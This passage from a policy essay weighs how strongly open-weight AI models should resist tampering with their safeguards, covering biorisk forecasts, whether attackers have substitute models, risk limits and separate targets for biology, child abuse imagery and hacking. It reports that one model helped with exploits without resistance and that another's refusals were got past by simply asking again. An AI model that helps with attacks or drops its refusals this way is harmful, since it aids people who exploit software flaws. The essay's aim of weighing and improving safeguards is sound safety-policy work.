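The inputs are also connected. If half of the fine-tuners left instead of a fifth, the added cost would fall to 65,000, because leaving costs less than staying. The lower cost favors the high target, but fine-tuners can leave easily only if there are good alternatives, many of which attackers can also use. A developer should therefore be suspicious of any calculation that assumes legitimate users can switch models and attackers can't.

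*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models release decisions in more detail and includes a loss to defenders that this rule leaves out. In its model, a safeguard reduces misuse by opportunistic attackers by a share δ, and also reduces what defenders gain from the AI model by a share f. For example, a safeguard that hinders work on security code could slow the people fixing software flaws as well as those exploiting them. The paper applies the deterrence to attackers with few resources, on the grounds that broad release mainly changes how many of them can act. This gives some support to a lower target.

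### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

| Input | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fine-tuners | Counts of public derivatives | Private models |
| Cost to each | Tests of small hardened models | The value of the loss in time or money |
| Share who leave | Switching for other reasons | Any leading model with strong hardening |
| Expected harm (H) | Forecasts and a laboratory trial | Agreement, even roughly |
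| Share stopped (s) | Researchers' attacks | What real attackers would try |
| Share without a substitute (u) | Some tests of rival models | Routine comparisons before release |

Estimates of the harm vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

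A later trial was more reassuring about the models of that time. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. We can infer little from this result about the much stronger models available now.

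Parry and colleagues also asked 77 forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, though o3 had passed the virology test by then. If the experts in the first survey had been right about how that would affect the risk, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people and used slightly different definitions, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the forecasts leave the risk very uncertain.

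Individual forecasters disagreed even more, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For an outbreak that kills exactly 100,000 people, that means anywhere from 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. These figures cover every human cause, including laboratory accidents, so the part due to one open model would be smaller and harder to estimate. In the invented example, dividing H by 200 would make the high target look absurd, and multiplying it by 200 would make almost any cost acceptable.

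The evidence on substitutes is better, at least for hacking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without resistance. The safeguards of the open models AISI tested also largely failed to impede it, and it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. An attacker stopped by a hardened model of about the same ability could use one of these models instead, so u would be close to zero.

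A developer whose model is well ahead of unprotected ones has a stronger case, but only until they catch up. Suppose a hardened model has a six-month lead, and attackers would otherwise misuse it at a steady rate for three years. Attackers have a substitute after six months, so u is only about 17%. It would be higher if most of the damage would have come in the first few months, before defenders could fix the flaws the model can find.

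Developers could get a much better measure of the risk a model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a model adds very little risk if the same abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but that most evaluations don't systematically compare the model with those alternatives. Running the same dangerous-capability tests on a few rival models would cost far less than developing a new safeguard.

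### Should a catastrophe be averaged?

The rule treats a certain loss of 400,000 units ($40 million) as exactly as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 400 million units ($40 billion). Many people would disagree, because a society can absorb a series of moderate losses but may not recover from a single enormous one. The people harmed would also mostly be people who got nothing from the model, so savings for fine-tuners don't compensate them.

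Averaging is useful because it gives a developer a reason to stop adding precautions at some point. Someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any capable model, so if every small chance of disaster justified any precaution, nobody could publish one. But averaging works well only when the probabilities are roughly known. With estimates that differ 200-fold, the result depends mostly on which forecaster the developer chose to believe.

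If s is zero, the safeguard prevents no harm, however large H is. But if H is large enough, even an s of 1% can justify a large added cost. Suppose H is 40 million units and half of the attackers stopped have no substitute. A safeguard with an s of 1% then prevents 200,000 units of harm, more than twice the added cost in the example, but leaves at least 99% of the harm in place. A developer who expects that much harm should ask whether to publish the model at all, and a weak safeguard could make publishing it look responsible.

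For catastrophic harm, a limit on risk seems more sensible than an average. The developer first decides how much added risk is tolerable, then looks for the least burdensome set of measures that stays below that limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had closed weights and protection against trick prompts, and companies that make DNA had to screen their customers and orders. A limit of 0.2 percentage points above the 0.3% baseline would permit the second situation but not the first.

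The package behind those figures included closed weights, so a hardened open model might not achieve the same reduction. Still, the figures suggest that some of the most useful protection may come from outside the model, without hindering people who fine-tune it.

Setting a limit still requires a developer to judge how much risk to accept, and using the forecasts this way doesn't make them more accurate. But a limit prevents many small conveniences from adding up to a reason to accept a small chance of disaster.

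### Different targets for different subjects

A developer can set different targets for different capabilities. The case for a high target is strongest for knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the possible harm is extreme, few people need the most sensitive material, and filtering the training data has protected models better than hardening them afterwards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say the aim should be to keep such abilities away from novices. But a novice in biology may be a good programmer or have help from one, so the safeguard needs to withstand a practitioner.

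Safeguards designed to resist sophisticated attackers place a heavy burden on virologists, so they make sense only for a narrow set of knowledge and should not cover everything that mentions a virus. They are also harder to justify if a model with the same knowledge is already available without them.

General refusals warrant only a low target for tamper resistance. They cover a huge range of requests, most of which could not lead to a catastrophe, and uncensored copies appear so readily that u is small. A mild safeguard that keeps a shop's chatbot from losing its refusals by accident would achieve most of what is realistic. It would not be worth making every fine-tuner accept a worse model in order to delay a determined hobbyist.

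No legitimate fine-tuner needs a model to produce sexual images of children, so designing for sophisticated attackers is justified in this case, as long as the method does not also damage ordinary image-making. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 said its broad filter did. The Singapore Consensus calls for shared filters for training data and for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The benefit will be limited at first because older models that can produce such images will remain available.

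Hacking is the hardest case because the potential harm is large, but attackers already have unprotected models, and a safeguard strong enough to stop a skilled attacker could also hinder security teams trying to fix flaws. The Singapore Consensus priorities for hacking reflect this, as they include harder tests of what models can do, faster patching and better tools for defenders, but don't call for removing the ability from open models. Safeguards probably need to stop only unsophisticated attackers if a model is no more capable than its unprotected rivals. When a model is far ahead, delaying its release would give defenders time without making it worse for later fine-tuners.
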